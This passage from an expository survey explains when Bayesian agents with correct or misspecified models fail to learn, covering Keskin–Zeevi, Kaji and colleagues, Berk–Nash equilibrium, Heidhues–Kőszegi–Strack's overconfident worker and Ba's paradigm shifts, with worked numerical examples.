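In their main model the outcome is θx plus noise, where x is the action and θ the unknown sensitivity. An action of zero reveals nothing about θ. One of their applications is a physician who knows how patients respond to the standard dose but not how they respond to a change in it. If x is the change, the physician learns nothing from prescribing the standard dose. After t periods, the least-squares estimate equals

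θ + (sum of x × noise) / (sum of x²)

so the sum of squared actions measures the information so far. In their example θ is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the first action is 1, and every later action is the current estimate minus 1. An estimate of 1 then leads to an action of 0, which leaves the estimate at 1. In 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 periods, 20 percent of the estimates converged to 1. When Keskin and Zeevi extended the runs to 30,000 periods, the same 20 percent were still there.

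They prove that the estimates converge to the truth if the sum of squared actions grows without limit, and to the uninformative value otherwise. When the agent's action always rises with the estimate, or always falls with it, at a rate between fixed positive bounds, the agent gets stuck with positive probability if some possible estimate leads to the uninformative action, and learns the truth with certainty if none does. A physician whose rule always prescribes more than the standard dose would therefore learn how patients respond.

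Keskin and Zeevi found that most changes in the environment do not keep the agent from getting stuck. When θ climbed from 2.5 to 4.5 and back in steps of 0.001, the agent still got stuck in 20 percent of the runs. If its own actions had followed such a cycle, it would have learned. When θ followed a random walk, which can wander back towards the uninformative value, the share rose to about 45 percent. The agent escaped only when θ kept moving away from that value. When θ was 1 plus the square root of 8 log(t + 1), it rose from about 3.4 to 9.6 over 10,000 periods, and the agent kept track of it in more than 96 percent of the runs. As θ grows, the agent takes larger actions, and the noise matters less. Keskin and Zeevi prove that, for any probability below one, replacing the 8 with a large enough number keeps the agent from getting stuck with at least that probability.

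They also found a remedy that involves no deliberate experiments, which is for the agent to estimate θ from a limited window of recent observations. When the window contains only small actions, the estimate becomes very noisy, and the noise tends to push the next action away from zero.

### When every settled action is uninformative

McLennan's seller and the certainty-equivalent controller get stuck at one special action. In the model that Kaji and colleagues study, every action, including the best one, becomes uninformative once the agent has settled on it.

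The mean outcome in this model is α + βx, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent starts with a normal prior over both the intercept α and the slope β. Let V be the precision of its belief about the slope, which is 1 divided by the variance of that belief. Let x̄ be the average of past actions and A the number of observations, with the prior counted as some extra observations in both. After an action x,

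new V = V + A/(A + 1) × (x − x̄)²

The agent learns the truth if V grows without limit. Otherwise, it settles on an action and keeps a wrong estimate of the slope. As the agent approaches the best action for the true line, it produces less and less evidence about the slope.

It might still learn if its actions kept varying enough on the way. Take the myopic advertising firm, whose action equals its slope estimate. If the latest action differs from the past average by a gap D, the outcome moves the slope estimate by about D × noise/V, and the next action moves by the same amount. The next gap is therefore about

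D × (1 + noise/V)

The multiplier is 1 on average, but as with beliefs near a trap, a rise and a fall of the same percentage together leave the gap smaller. With V at 4, the gap typically shrinks by about 3 percent per period, to roughly a thirtieth of its size after 100 periods. A smaller gap produces less information about the slope, so the next change in the estimate is smaller too.

This shrinkage weakens as V rises, so it was not obvious whether the gaps would die out fast enough to keep V bounded. Kaji and colleagues prove that they do for any rule that meets two conditions when the agent is nearly certain. The action must be a smooth function of the belief, and it must respond when the slope estimate changes but the predicted outcome at the current action does not. They call the second condition transversality. Under these conditions, the agent has zero probability of learning the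 truth. The same holds if the rule keeps the action at a limit such as a spending cap. Smooth rules under which some agents learn are exceptional in a precise topological sense.

In a simulation, 2,000 myopic advertisers began with the same prior, centred on the true values α = β = 10, and differed only in their luck. After 5,000 periods, their estimates had almost stopped changing, with 56 percent of the advertisers overestimating the intercept and 44 percent underestimating it. In earlier economic models by Heidhues and co-authors, overconfident people fail to learn because they hold a fixed false belief about their own ability. The simulated advertisers hold no fixed belief, and chance makes some overconfident and others underconfident.

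Transversality can seem backwards, because one would expect a more responsive agent to experiment more. An agent that always chooses the action it predicts will hit the target exactly violates the condition, because it does not move when its slope estimate changes but its prediction at the current action stays the same. Kaji and colleagues show that an agent of this kind, which minimises the expected squared distance from the target, can learn the truth with probability close to one. Its gaps also shrink to zero, but so slowly that the sum of their squares grows without bound.

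That exception is fragile. If a central bank aims at an inflation target but also bears any cost, however small, for using its policy instrument, it almost surely fails to learn the instrument's effect. A myopic bank that is unsure of this effect stays close to its past average policy, but a bolder bank that treats its estimates as exact also fails to learn, so caution is not the cause.

### What an experiment costs and what it is worth

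None of these rules accounts for the value of information. A firm that does account for it may choose to experiment, depending on how precise its slope estimate already is.

Suppose the advertising firm's slope estimate and its average past action are both b. Moving to b + d for one period lowers its expected payoff by d²/2. In return, V rises by about d². A firm whose slope estimate is wrong by e loses e²/2 per period, so its expected loss is 1/(2V). The experiment lowers this to 1/(2(V + d²)) in every later period. A constant stream of payoffs that starts next period is worth δ/(1 − δ) times one period's payoff today, so the experiment is worth its cost if

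δ/(1 − δ) > V × (V + d²)

When d is small, the cost and value of the experiment are both second-order, meaning proportional to d². Halving d cuts both to a quarter, so shrinking an experiment that isn't worth its cost doesn't make it worthwhile. Once V exceeds the square root of δ/(1 − δ), no experiment of any size is worth its cost. When V is lower, the best single experiment raises it to exactly that level.

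| Discount factor | V at which experiments stop paying | Standard deviation of the slope belief | Expected loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 31.6 | 0.18 | 0.016 |

This calculation covers a single experiment and leaves out what the firm learns from its ordinary adjustments. A full solution is much harder, because the best policy may jump from one action to another as beliefs change, and the proof for smooth rules does not cover jumps. Kaji and colleagues handle this by showing that near a settled belief, an optimal action always lies close to a smooth rule. A departure of size d from that rule loses at least some multiple of d². The only possible gain is the chance that beliefs leave the neighbourhood altogether, which is worth at most a multiple of s⁴, where the small quantity s is the remaining uncertainty about the mean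 outcome plus the current gap. An optimal departure is therefore at most a multiple of s², which is too small to stop the gaps from shrinking.

They conclude that, for every discount factor below one, an agent following an optimal policy ends with a wrong slope estimate with probability one, provided that the true parameters are *regular*. Parameters are regular if someone who knew them would have a single best action and that action meets certain local conditions. If the action lies inside the permitted range, the payoff must curve downwards around it and must depend, at the margin, on the mean outcome. If it lies at an end of the range, the payoff must still be rising as the action approaches that end. For the advertising firm, the only exceptions are slopes equal to one of the limits on x. For a seller that sets a price, the exceptions lie on five lines in the plane of intercepts and slopes.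 A normal prior gives these exceptions zero probability, so both agents can be sure in advance that they will end with a wrong estimate. They still follow the policy because they cannot tell whether the estimate will be too high or too low, and they would expect to lose more profit by experimenting to find out than they would gain from the answer.

The theorem does not give the size of the error, but the table suggests that a patient agent's error is often small. For the firm whose best payoff is 60, an expected loss of 0.05 is less than 0.1% of that payoff. Such a firm also knows roughly how unsure it is, because the variance of its belief about the slope stays positive.

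Large errors can last if the agent starts out too confident. Kaji and colleagues prove that near almost any wrong but self-consistent belief, such as 26 + 2x, there are priors from which an optimal agent will probably never move far. If the truth is 10 + 10x, a firm with that belief loses 32 per period. But with V at 10, its standard deviation for the slope is 0.32, so the true slope is 25 standard deviations from its estimate. The firm's model class contains the truth, but its prior there is barely above zero.

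The priors in their simulations were less extreme. With a true slope of 1 and a discount factor of 0.6, firms that started with V at 4 and estimates of 0.5 and 1.5 had median estimates of 0.53 and 1.36 after 1,000 periods. By the rough calculation above, a firm with this discount factor stops experimenting once V reaches about 1.2, so these firms had no reason to experiment even at the start.

### Do patient agents not learn after all?

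Machine learning has many methods that do find the best action. One is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a candidate at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that candidate were true. In the bandit, a Thompson sampler never permanently abandons the risky option, so if the option is good, the sampler will eventually find out. When failures outnumber successes by five, it gives the option a 1.4 percent chance of being good, so it tries the option again after about 70 periods on average.

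Kaji and colleagues reply that an agent that eventually chooses the best action may not have taken the best route to it. In the bandit, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 quits at a lead of five because the expected loss from another trial exceeds the value of what it would learn. A Thompson sampler accepts that loss repeatedly. In the linear model, Kaji and colleagues prove that any policy with a positive chance of learning regular parameters is suboptimal for every discount factor below one. They judge policies by the agent's own prior and payoffs, so the result would not apply to an agent that valued knowledge for its own sake.

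An infinitely patient agent is the exception, because it cares only about its average payoff over an endless future, so temporary losses don't matter to it. Suppose the advertising firm moves by d = 1 in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. In the first 10,000 periods it runs 100 of these experiments and loses 0.5 on each, an average of 0.005 per period. The average loss keeps falling towards zero, while V grows without limit. Kaji and colleagues show that a policy achieves the best possible long-run average exactly when its total shortfall, compared with an agent that knows the truth, grows more slowly than the number of periods. Researchers who study bandits usually judge methods by this total shortfall, called regret. A method can therefore be excellent by their standard even though any agent with a discount factor below one would reject it.

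Patience helps in each of these models, but to different degrees. In the bandit, it makes the agent unlikely to abandon a good option, and in McLennan's example, enough patience removes the trap. In the linear model, it reduces the final error but never eliminates it, because repeating the best action gives the agent no more information about the slope.

The linear result depends on an environment with no other source of variation. The intercept and slope never change, no opponent reacts to the agent, and all the data come from the agent's own actions. Kaji and colleagues note that variation from elsewhere could change the conclusion. By the formula for V, a small amount would be enough. If clerical errors moved the firm's advertising by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 each period, and the firm recorded what it actually spent, V would grow by about 0.01 per period, or about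 100 over 10,000 periods. The firm would eventually learn the slope without ever deciding to experiment. A fixed cost of changing the action has the opposite effect, because an optimal agent then eventually stops changing it.

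## The best fit inside a wrong model

The advertising firm, the physician and McLennan's seller could in principle have learned the truth, because their model classes contained it. An agent whose model class omits the truth can at most settle on the model in the class that fits best. Which model fits best depends on how the agent behaves, and that model in turn shapes the agent's behaviour.

### Two conditions and a loop

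Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined the points where this mutual dependence comes to rest. Let σ(a) be the share of periods in which the agent takes action a. The shares form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if a single belief meets two conditions. Every action with a positive share must give the highest expected payoff under that belief, and the belief must put weight only on values of θ that minimise

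Σ σ(a) × KL( Q(· | a), Qθ(· | a) ), summed over the actions a

The shares determine how much weight each action's data get, the weighted data determine the best-fitting θ, and that θ determines which actions are worth taking. In equilibrium, these are the actions the agent started with.

The older concepts of self-confirming and Nash equilibrium are special cases. If the class contains the truth, the smallest possible sum is zero, so a best-fitting belief is exactly right about the outcomes of the actions the agent takes, and the equilibrium is self-confirming. If the data also rule out every other outcome distribution in the class, the agent acts as if it knew the truth, and the equilibrium is Nash.

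Esponda and Pouzo sketch a proof that if an agent's actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. If the actions approach a*, almost all of the data eventually come from actions near a*, so by the extended version of Berk's theorem the posterior concentrates on the parameters that fit best at a*. The agent's action is optimal under its belief in every period, and expected payoffs change smoothly with beliefs. If a* were clearly worse than some alternative under the limiting belief, it would already have been worse under the beliefs just before the limit, and the agent would have moved away. So a* is optimal under a best-fitting belief, as the definition requires.

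The theorem does not guarantee that actions converge, or that an agent can reach every equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo found that an agent who optimises exactly does not converge to some equilibria if its prior rules out no model in the class. They could guarantee convergence to a chosen equilibrium only for myopic agents whose small optimisation mistakes fade over time.

### An overconfident worker

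*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies people who are certain that their ability is higher than it is and who learn about everything else. In one example, a worker's mean output is (ability + effort) × return, where the return is an unknown feature of the job. Let true ability be 1, the true return be 3, and the cost of effort a be a²/2. Mean output is then 3(1 + a). An extra unit of effort adds 3 to output and about a to cost, so the best effort is 3, which gives an output of 12 and a payoff (output minus cost) of 7.5.

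The worker is sure that their ability is 2, so every candidate in the class has the form (2 + a)θ. A worker who believes the return is θ chooses a = θ. At a constant effort a, the best-fitting return is the one that predicts mean output correctly:

θ = 3(1 + a)/(2 + a)

Setting a equal to θ gives a² − a − 3 = 0, whose positive solution is (1 + √13)/2, or about 2.30. At this effort the worker expects an output of (2 + 2.30) × 2.30, and true mean output is 3 × (1 + 2.30). Both are about 9.91 when calculated from the unrounded effort. The payoff is 7.26.

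Like the advertising firm at x = 2, the worker is exactly right about the results of the chosen action and wrong about other actions. But the firm could have settled by chance on any of infinitely many lines, including the true one, while the only model in the worker's class that the worker can settle on is wrong.

Suppose the worker starts with the correct return of 3 and changes their effort so rarely that their belief settles between changes. At an effort of 3, they expect an output of 15 but get 12. Since they don't doubt their ability, they conclude that the return is 12/5 = 2.4 and cut their effort to 2.4. Output falls to 10.2, which is less than the 10.56 they now expect, so they lower their estimate to 2.32. The next estimate is 2.305, and so on towards 2.303. If their employer had fixed effort at 3, their estimate would have stayed at 2.4, which is closer to the truth. Heidhues and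 colleagues call such learning self-defeating, because being free to act on what one has learned makes the belief less accurate.

Patience doesn't help the worker discover the error. The worker thinks that output divided by (2 + a) is an unbiased measurement of the return at any effort, so they expect to learn the return whatever effort they choose and eventually see no value in trying a different one. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, for output functions of this kind and under some regularity conditions, a forward-looking agent converges to the same belief as a myopic one.

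Overconfidence can even make someone quit a job they should keep. Suppose the worker could earn 7.4 elsewhere. At first they expect 15 − 4.5 = 10.5 from the job and stay. In the end they expect 7.26 and leave, although a worker who knew their own ability would stay and earn 7.5.

### A monopolist that never settles

Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that the actions of an agent with a misspecified model may never converge. In Esponda and Pouzo's version of his example, a monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10. True mean sales are 34 at a price of 2 and 2 at a price of 10, so mean revenue is 68 at the lower price and 20 at the higher. The monopolist believes that mean sales at price p are a − bp, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The only line through both true means is 42 − 4p, which lies outside these limits.

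If the monopolist always charged 2, the only line in its class that fits sales of 34 would be 40 − 3p. That line predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the monopolist would switch. If it always charged 10, the lines that fit sales of 2 would run from 33 − 3.1p to 37 − 3.5p. These all predict revenue between 53 and 60 at the low price, so it would switch back. Neither price is an equilibrium on its own, and by the convergence theorem the monopolist never settles on one.

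The equilibrium is therefore a mixture. Let s be the share of periods at a price of 10. When s is small, the best-fitting line has its intercept at the limit of 40 and a slope of

(3 + 92s)/(1 + 24s)

With an intercept of 40, both prices promise the same revenue only if the slope is 10/3, which requires s = 1/36.

| Price | Share of periods | Predicted sales | True mean sales | Predicted revenue | True mean revenue |
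|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35/36 | 33.3 | 34 | 66.7 | 68 |
| 10 | 1/36 | 6.7 | 2 | 66.7 | 20 |
| Average | | | | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Each period, the monopolist charges the price that looks better under its current belief, rather than choosing at random. While the share of high prices, s, is below 1/36, the fitted slope is below 10/3 and the high price looks better. Once a period at 10 pushes the share above 1/36, the low price looks better until enough periods at 2 bring the share back down. Leaving noise aside, a monopolist that charged 10 in its first 100 periods would charge 2 until about period 3,600. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) develops a general method for such cases. Each new period changes the shares by a smaller amount, and after many periods the belief is close to the best fit for the current shares, so a differential equation can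 describe how the shares change without tracking every belief. In this case, the equation moves s towards 1/36 from both sides, so the long-run share is 1/36 with probability one, although the price never converges.

### Exact and visible misfits

Neither the worker's class of models nor the monopolist's contains the truth, but only the worker's predictions are right. The worker repeats a single effort, so there is only one mean to match, and one adjustable number is enough to match it. The monopolist has two means to match, and restrictions on the line's intercept and slope prevent it from matching both.

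Heidhues and colleagues show that a worker whose belief has converged can compare actual with predicted output in every past period and find that the gaps have exactly the distribution the worker expects from noise. If the monopolist made the same comparison, a single observation at the high price would usually expose its error. With noise of standard deviation 1, as the monopolist assumes, sales at that price fall short of its prediction by 4.7 standard deviations on average.

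To find its error, though, the monopolist would have to look at each price separately. The table's last row shows that average revenue over all periods is exactly what the monopolist predicts, so it would find nothing wrong if it checked only its total income. The two match because the best-fitting slope makes the prediction errors, each multiplied by its price, average to zero, and a sales error multiplied by its price is a revenue error. The monopolist loses 1.33 per period, or about 2 percent, compared with always charging 2.

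A buyer who overlooks adverse selection is in the worker's position. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from Esponda (2008), a buyer offers a price, and the seller accepts if the item is worth no more than that to them. Suppose the item's value to the seller is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and its value to the buyer is 30 higher. Higher offers bring in better items, and the best offer is 30, which earns the buyer 4.5 on average. The buyer, however, believes that the quality of the items doesn't depend on the offer. At an offer of 20, sellers accept a fifth of the time, and the items they sell are worth 40 to the buyer on average. If the average were 40 at every offer, 20 would be the best offer. The buyer therefore keeps offering 20 and earns 4 on average. Every purchase fits their belief, which implies that offering 30 would earn only 3.

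### Which equilibria attract

An agent may have several equilibria, and chance can determine which one it reaches. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, describe a producer who chooses an output of 1 or 2. A rival sees this choice before choosing its own output, but the producer thinks the rival chooses without seeing it. The rival's output averages 5/3 if the producer's is low and 4/3 if it is high. For each unit it produces, the producer earns 4.5 minus the two firms' total output, so high output earns 2.33 on average and low output earns 1.83. But a producer that has settled on low output sees the rival averaging 5/3 and expects that average to stay the same if it raises its own output. It therefore calculates that high output would earn only 1.67. From any prior that rules out no candidate in the class, the producer has a positive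 probability of ending at either output.

Both outputs are uniformly strict equilibria, meaning that each is the unique best choice under every belief that puts all its weight on the parameters that fit best at that action. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions and outcomes, these are exactly the actions to which play converges with high probability from nearby beliefs. Whatever the discount factor, that probability can be made arbitrarily close to one if the agent's initial belief puts enough weight close to the best-fitting predictions.

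When an agent's belief is close to the best fits, the action is clearly better than any other. Even a patient agent then takes the action, because an agent that is nearly certain expects to learn little from experimenting. The resulting data tend to strengthen the same belief. A run of bad luck could move the belief away from the best fits, but this is unlikely if the belief starts very close to them. Conversely, if another action is at least as good under some best-fitting belief, an agent that starts out certain of that belief can take the other action forever.

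A tie between candidate models can destroy an equilibrium. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, a seller can charge any whole-number price from 3 to 7, and customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7. The seller considers only an even spread from 0 to 8 or one from 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy, while the two models predict 3/8 and 5/8. The models fit equally badly, as two biased coins can when the true coin is fair, so the seller's odds between them rise and fall without limit. A price of 5 is best only if the higher range is right. Eventually a run of refusals makes the lower range seem likelier, and a myopic seller cuts the price to 4. At that price three quarters of customers buy, exactly as the higher range predicts, so the seller soon returns to 5.

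The seller keeps changing its price forever, but the share of periods in which it charges 5 approaches one. Its stays at 4 have a finite average length, but at 5 its belief wanders without drift and can take so long to come back that the average stay is infinite. An observer who looked only at long-run frequencies would wrongly conclude that the seller had settled on 5.

### Why a patient agent may keep cycling

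Patience made learning more likely in the bandit and in McLennan's example, but with a misspecified model it can prevent beliefs from settling. Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack showed in 2017 that forward-looking agents may keep seeing a benefit from experimenting, so that their beliefs never converge in situations where a myopic agent's beliefs would.

A change to McLennan's example shows how this can happen. The seller again considers the steep line 1.1 − 0.6p and the flat line 0.9 − 0.4p, which cross at a price of 1. The true demand curve now has a kink at that price, following the flat line below 1 and the steep line above 1. A seller that thinks the steep line more likely charges less than 1, where customers behave as the flat line predicts, and one that thinks the flat line more likely charges more than 1, where they behave as the steep line predicts. Either way, the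 data move the seller's probability for each line towards one half.

A myopic seller's price therefore approaches the uninformative price of 1, as before. This is the best price for the kinked curve, so the myopic seller's revenue approaches the maximum of 0.50 per customer. A sufficiently patient seller won't stay at that price. When it considers the two lines equally likely, it expects to gain more from learning which is true than it loses by experimenting, so it picks a price at which the lines differ. Its experiments make it confident in one line, and it charges the price that suits that line, but the sales at that price then reduce its confidence. When it is nearly sure of one line or the other, it charges about 0.92 or 1.125 and earns 0.49 or 0.48 per customer, respectively.

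In a correctly specified class, an agent that keeps getting informative data eventually becomes certain of the truth and has nothing left to learn. The patient seller also keeps getting informative data, but each line looks worse at the price that would be best if that line were true. When forward-looking agents do settle, they expect to learn nothing further from the actions they keep taking. Esponda and Pouzo show that if the tied candidates then give the same predictions for those actions, the agent's long-run behaviour is an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium.

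### Limits on behaviour that never settles

Proving that actions converge is often hard. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that a common condition for convergence excludes bandit problems, where beliefs may remain mixed forever. In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) found limits on long-run behaviour that hold whether or not it converges.

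The procedure starts with the set of all actions. For each possible mixture of these actions, it finds the best-fitting parameters, and it keeps only the actions that are optimal under some belief in those parameters. It then repeats this step with the smaller set, because actions that the agent has abandoned no longer produce data. The actions that survive every repetition form the Berk–Nash rationalizable set. This is the largest set in which each action is optimal under a belief that fits data produced by actions in the set. With probability one, every action that the agent takes infinitely often belongs to it.

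If the overconfident worker's effort is constant at a, the best-fitting return is 3(1 + a)/(2 + a), which rises with effort. For a mixture of efforts, the best-fitting return lies between the values for the lowest and the highest. So if effort can range from 0 to 10, the estimated return must eventually lie between 1.5 and 2.75, and so must effort.

| Step | Lowest surviving effort | Highest surviving effort |
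|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 2.276 | 2.313 |
| 4 | 2.298 | 2.304 |

The range shrinks toward 2.303, and when only one action remains, the agent's actions converge to it with probability one. Heidhues and colleagues use similar reasoning in their convergence proof. They identify which values of the unknown quantity the agent eventually rules out, use that to limit its actions, and use those limits to rule out more values.

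Elimination sometimes rules out nothing. In the monopolist's case, each price is optimal under a belief that fits the data from the other price, so both prices survive. Only the calculation with shares shows that the high price is rare.

### Does a small error do small harm?

The worker's loss shrinks as their overestimate shrinks. If they believe their ability is 1.1 instead of 2, their effort settles at 2.93 and their loss falls from 0.24 to 0.003. As the overestimate approaches zero, effort approaches the best level, and close to that level the loss is proportional to the square of the error in effort. In *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, Ghosh (2024) derives an upper bound on the loss from misspecification for a broader family of problems, in which the agent's actions also affect its future circumstances.

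Some errors do no harm in the long run. Heidhues and colleagues consider a team whose output depends on one member's effort and on the members' total ability. If that member overrates themselves, they will underrate their teammates by just enough to get the total right, and will choose the best effort. The two mistakes can cancel completely because the member cannot separate their own ability from that of their teammates.

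In other cases learning amplifies the error. In one example, a team's output is the manager's ability plus a teammate's quality, minus 0.9 for each unit by which the manager's delegation misses the right level, which equals the teammate's quality. True ability and quality are both zero, so the right level is zero too, but the manager believes their own ability is 1. If delegation were fixed at the right level, the manager would judge the teammate's quality to be −0.53. But a manager who can delegate less does so, which lowers output and makes the teammate look even worse. The process stops when the manager judges the teammate's quality to be −10. The manager then expects an output of 1 − 10 = −9, and the excessive control produces exactly −0.9 × 10 = −9. An error of 1 has reduced output by 9. If each unit of misplaced delegation reduced output by only 0.5, the judgement would stop at −2 and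 the loss would be 1, so the manager strays further from the best action when mistakes do more damage.

A manager who underrates their own ability by 1 loses only 0.47. Good results make them overrate the teammate, so they delegate too much, and the fall in output corrects their opinion. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in this kind of problem the loss from underconfidence never exceeds the underconfidence, while the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of the overconfidence.

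Even so, for a fixed cost of misplaced delegation, the manager's loss shrinks to zero with the error in the model. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii, the error in belief does not shrink. A person wants to know their talent θ, which is either 0.2 or 0.4, and pays for tests of precision a. The chance of passing is 0.30 + aθ, but the person believes it is 0.29 + aθ. Suppose θ is 0.2. At a precision of 1, the true chance of passing is 0.50. The person expects 0.49 if their talent is low and 0.69 if it is high, so the evidence strongly favours the truth. But a person who is nearly sure has little reason to pay for precise tests. At a precision of 0.05, the true chance is 0.31, and the person expects 0.30 if their talent is low and exactly 0.31 if it is high.

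Someone nearly certain that their talent is low therefore becomes less certain, while someone nearly certain that it is high does not, so the person comes to believe in a talent they lack. Reducing the mistake about the base rate from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the precision at which high talent fits perfectly from 0.05 to 0.005, but precision still falls below that level as the person becomes surer. Frick and co-authors prove that with more than two possible levels of talent, belief converges to the highest, whatever the truth.

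The two examples differ in whether the evidence stays informative as the agent grows confident. The worker's output is informative about the return at every level of effort, so a slight error about ability can shift the best fit only slightly. The informative part of the tests shrinks toward nothing as confidence grows, but the error about the base rate stays the same size and eventually outweighs it.

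Learning is similarly fragile when people learn from one another. Takeshi Murooka and Yuichi Yamamoto study players who misjudge a feature of their game and assume that their opponents share their view. Under some technical conditions, the players' beliefs have no chance of staying close to the truth, however slight the misjudgement. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), people learn from their predecessors' choices, but they cannot see all of them and mistake a missing record for a definite choice. In any particular environment, a small enough misperception may be harmless, but no misperception is small enough to be safe in every environment the paper considers. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* finds that when several explanations fit the data equally well, an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which one the agent adopts.

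### What the proofs need from an agent without doubts

Real managers and sellers sometimes suspect that their whole picture is wrong, so one may object that these results don't describe anyone. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge assuming that agents never consider that the truth may lie outside their class of models. The proofs use this assumption in three places.

As with the coin, the posterior compares candidates only with one another, so a misfit that they all share cancels out. In the monopolist's equilibrium, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best line in the class has a divergence of 0.52 per period. After 100 periods, the record would typically be more than 10²² times as probable under the true line as under that best line. The monopolist's belief does not respond, because the true line is not among the candidates.

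The proofs also require the posterior to exist. If a seller were certain that sales never exceed 50 and then sold 51, every candidate would have a likelihood of zero and Bayes' rule would give no posterior. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore assume that the candidates allow exactly the outcomes that can occur, so the agent may find an observation very improbable but never impossible. Esponda and Pouzo's original paper uses a weaker condition for the same purpose and shows that an equilibrium may not exist without it.

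Finally, the assumption leads a patient agent to value an experiment only for how well it distinguishes between candidates. If the overconfident worker varied their effort for a while, they would find that no return fits all their results. But they assign no probability to that discovery, so they give it no value.

The proofs do not require the agent to feel certain, or even to optimise. Esponda and Pouzo note that their results hold for any rule that links actions to beliefs, provided it has the same continuity properties as optimal choice. A manager who doubts their model but keeps refitting it and acting on the result will reach the same outcome as one who has no doubts.

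Whether a manager who acts on the doubt would discover the error depends on the kind of misfit. The worker at rest could compare predictions with results for years and find no reason to give up the model, so assuming that the worker never checks changes little. The monopolist would find a reason as soon as it compared predicted and actual sales at the high price, and it alternates endlessly only because it never makes that comparison. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies agents that make such comparisons and switch to a rival model when it fits sufficiently better.

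## Whether a learner that doubts its model would notice

To act on a doubt about its model, an agent needs an alternative and a rule for switching to it. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), the agent uses one model at a time and keeps a rival in reserve. It compares the two using the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the observed data. If a model has unknown parameters, its probability for the data is an average over their possible values, weighted by the prior. The agent switches when the Bayes factor in favour of the rival exceeds a threshold α > 1, and switches back only if the factor later falls below 1/α. Ba notes that the statisticians Kass and Raftery recommended a threshold of 20 for strong evidence.

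The agent could instead assign a probability to each of the two models and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule. Ba considers this unrealistic when the models conflict as deeply as earth-centred and sun-centred astronomy. Ba's agent also chooses its actions as if it would never switch, so it runs no experiments to find out which model is better.

### The monopolist's record and the worker's

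Suppose the monopolist's rival model is the true line, 42 − 4p, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold for the Bayes factor is 100. The logarithm of the Bayes factor in favour of the true line grows by an average of 0.52 per period, which is the long-run divergence of the monopolist's best line. At that rate, it takes about nine periods to reach the logarithm of 100, which is 4.6. But a period at the high price adds 10.9 on average, so one is usually enough, while a period at the low price adds only 0.22. A monopolist that started counting just after a high price would therefore need about 21 periods at the low one.

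After switching, the monopolist always charges 2. Its old class contains a line that fits sales at this price perfectly, so new data no longer count against the old model. But the Bayes factor uses all the data, and it would have to fall from above 100 to below 1/100 for the monopolist to switch back. If the rival model is true, the chance of this is at most one in 10,000.

The overconfident worker gets no such evidence after settling at an effort of 2.30, because their model's predictions at that effort match the truth, so the Bayes factor stops changing. They could find evidence at other efforts, such as 3, where they would expect an output of 11.5 but get 12 on average. About 39 periods at that effort would typically push the Bayes factor past 100. But the worker's model predicts that raising effort would only lose money.

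The worker might still discover the error before settling. A worker who starts out nearly sure that the return is 3 expects an output of 15 and gets 12. With unit noise, that gap typically multiplies the Bayes factor by 90 in one period, so the worker would switch after about two periods. A worker who starts out nearly sure that the return is 2.30 chooses the settled effort immediately and sees nothing wrong.

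### Which wrong models survive every rival

Ba proves a general rule that these two cases illustrate. A model survives if, with positive probability, the agent eventually uses it forever. A model can, for some prior, survive against every possible rival, including the true model, exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only this model would reach and stay in with positive probability.

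To see why such an equilibrium is necessary, suppose the rival model is true. Whenever the agent takes an action whose results its own model mispredicts, the expected logarithm of the Bayes factor rises. If this kept happening, the factor would eventually pass any threshold. So an agent that keeps its model must end up taking only actions whose results the model predicts exactly.

The other half of the proof starts from an agent that is nearly certain of the equilibrium belief, so its predictions almost equal the truth. Ba then applies Ville's inequality, by which the probability that a rival will ever look more than α times as likely as the truth is at most 1/α. With a threshold of 20, an agent that stays in the equilibrium therefore has at least about a 95 percent chance of never switching, whatever the rival.

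The condition that the agent stays in the equilibrium excludes some cases. In one of Ba's examples, an agent chooses between actions 1 and 3, and its payoff is the absolute value of an outcome that averages 1 under either action. The agent believes that the average is ω minus its action, where ω is 1, 2 or 3. If it is sure that ω is 2, action 1 is optimal and its prediction is right, but action 3 looks equally good. As long as the agent takes action 1, the values 1 and 3 fit the data equally badly, so the odds between them wander as they do for two equally biased coins. Whenever the agent finds ω = 1 more likely than ω = 3, it prefers action 3, where its prediction is wrong.

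### Overconfidence, underconfidence and shares

In Ba's main example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 0, 1.5 or 5. Mean sales are the sum of talent and effort, multiplied by demand. True talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1, which brings in 4 on average and leaves 2.5 after costs. The artist is sure of their talent, rightly or wrongly, and learns about demand from sales.

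An artist who believes their talent is 2 ends up making no effort and believing that demand is 1. They expect sales of (2 + 0) × 1 = 2, which matches the true mean of (1 + 0) × 2 = 2. They think a unit of effort would add 1 to sales and 1.5 to costs, so they don't try it. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, and the artist can keep the model whatever rival they compare it with.

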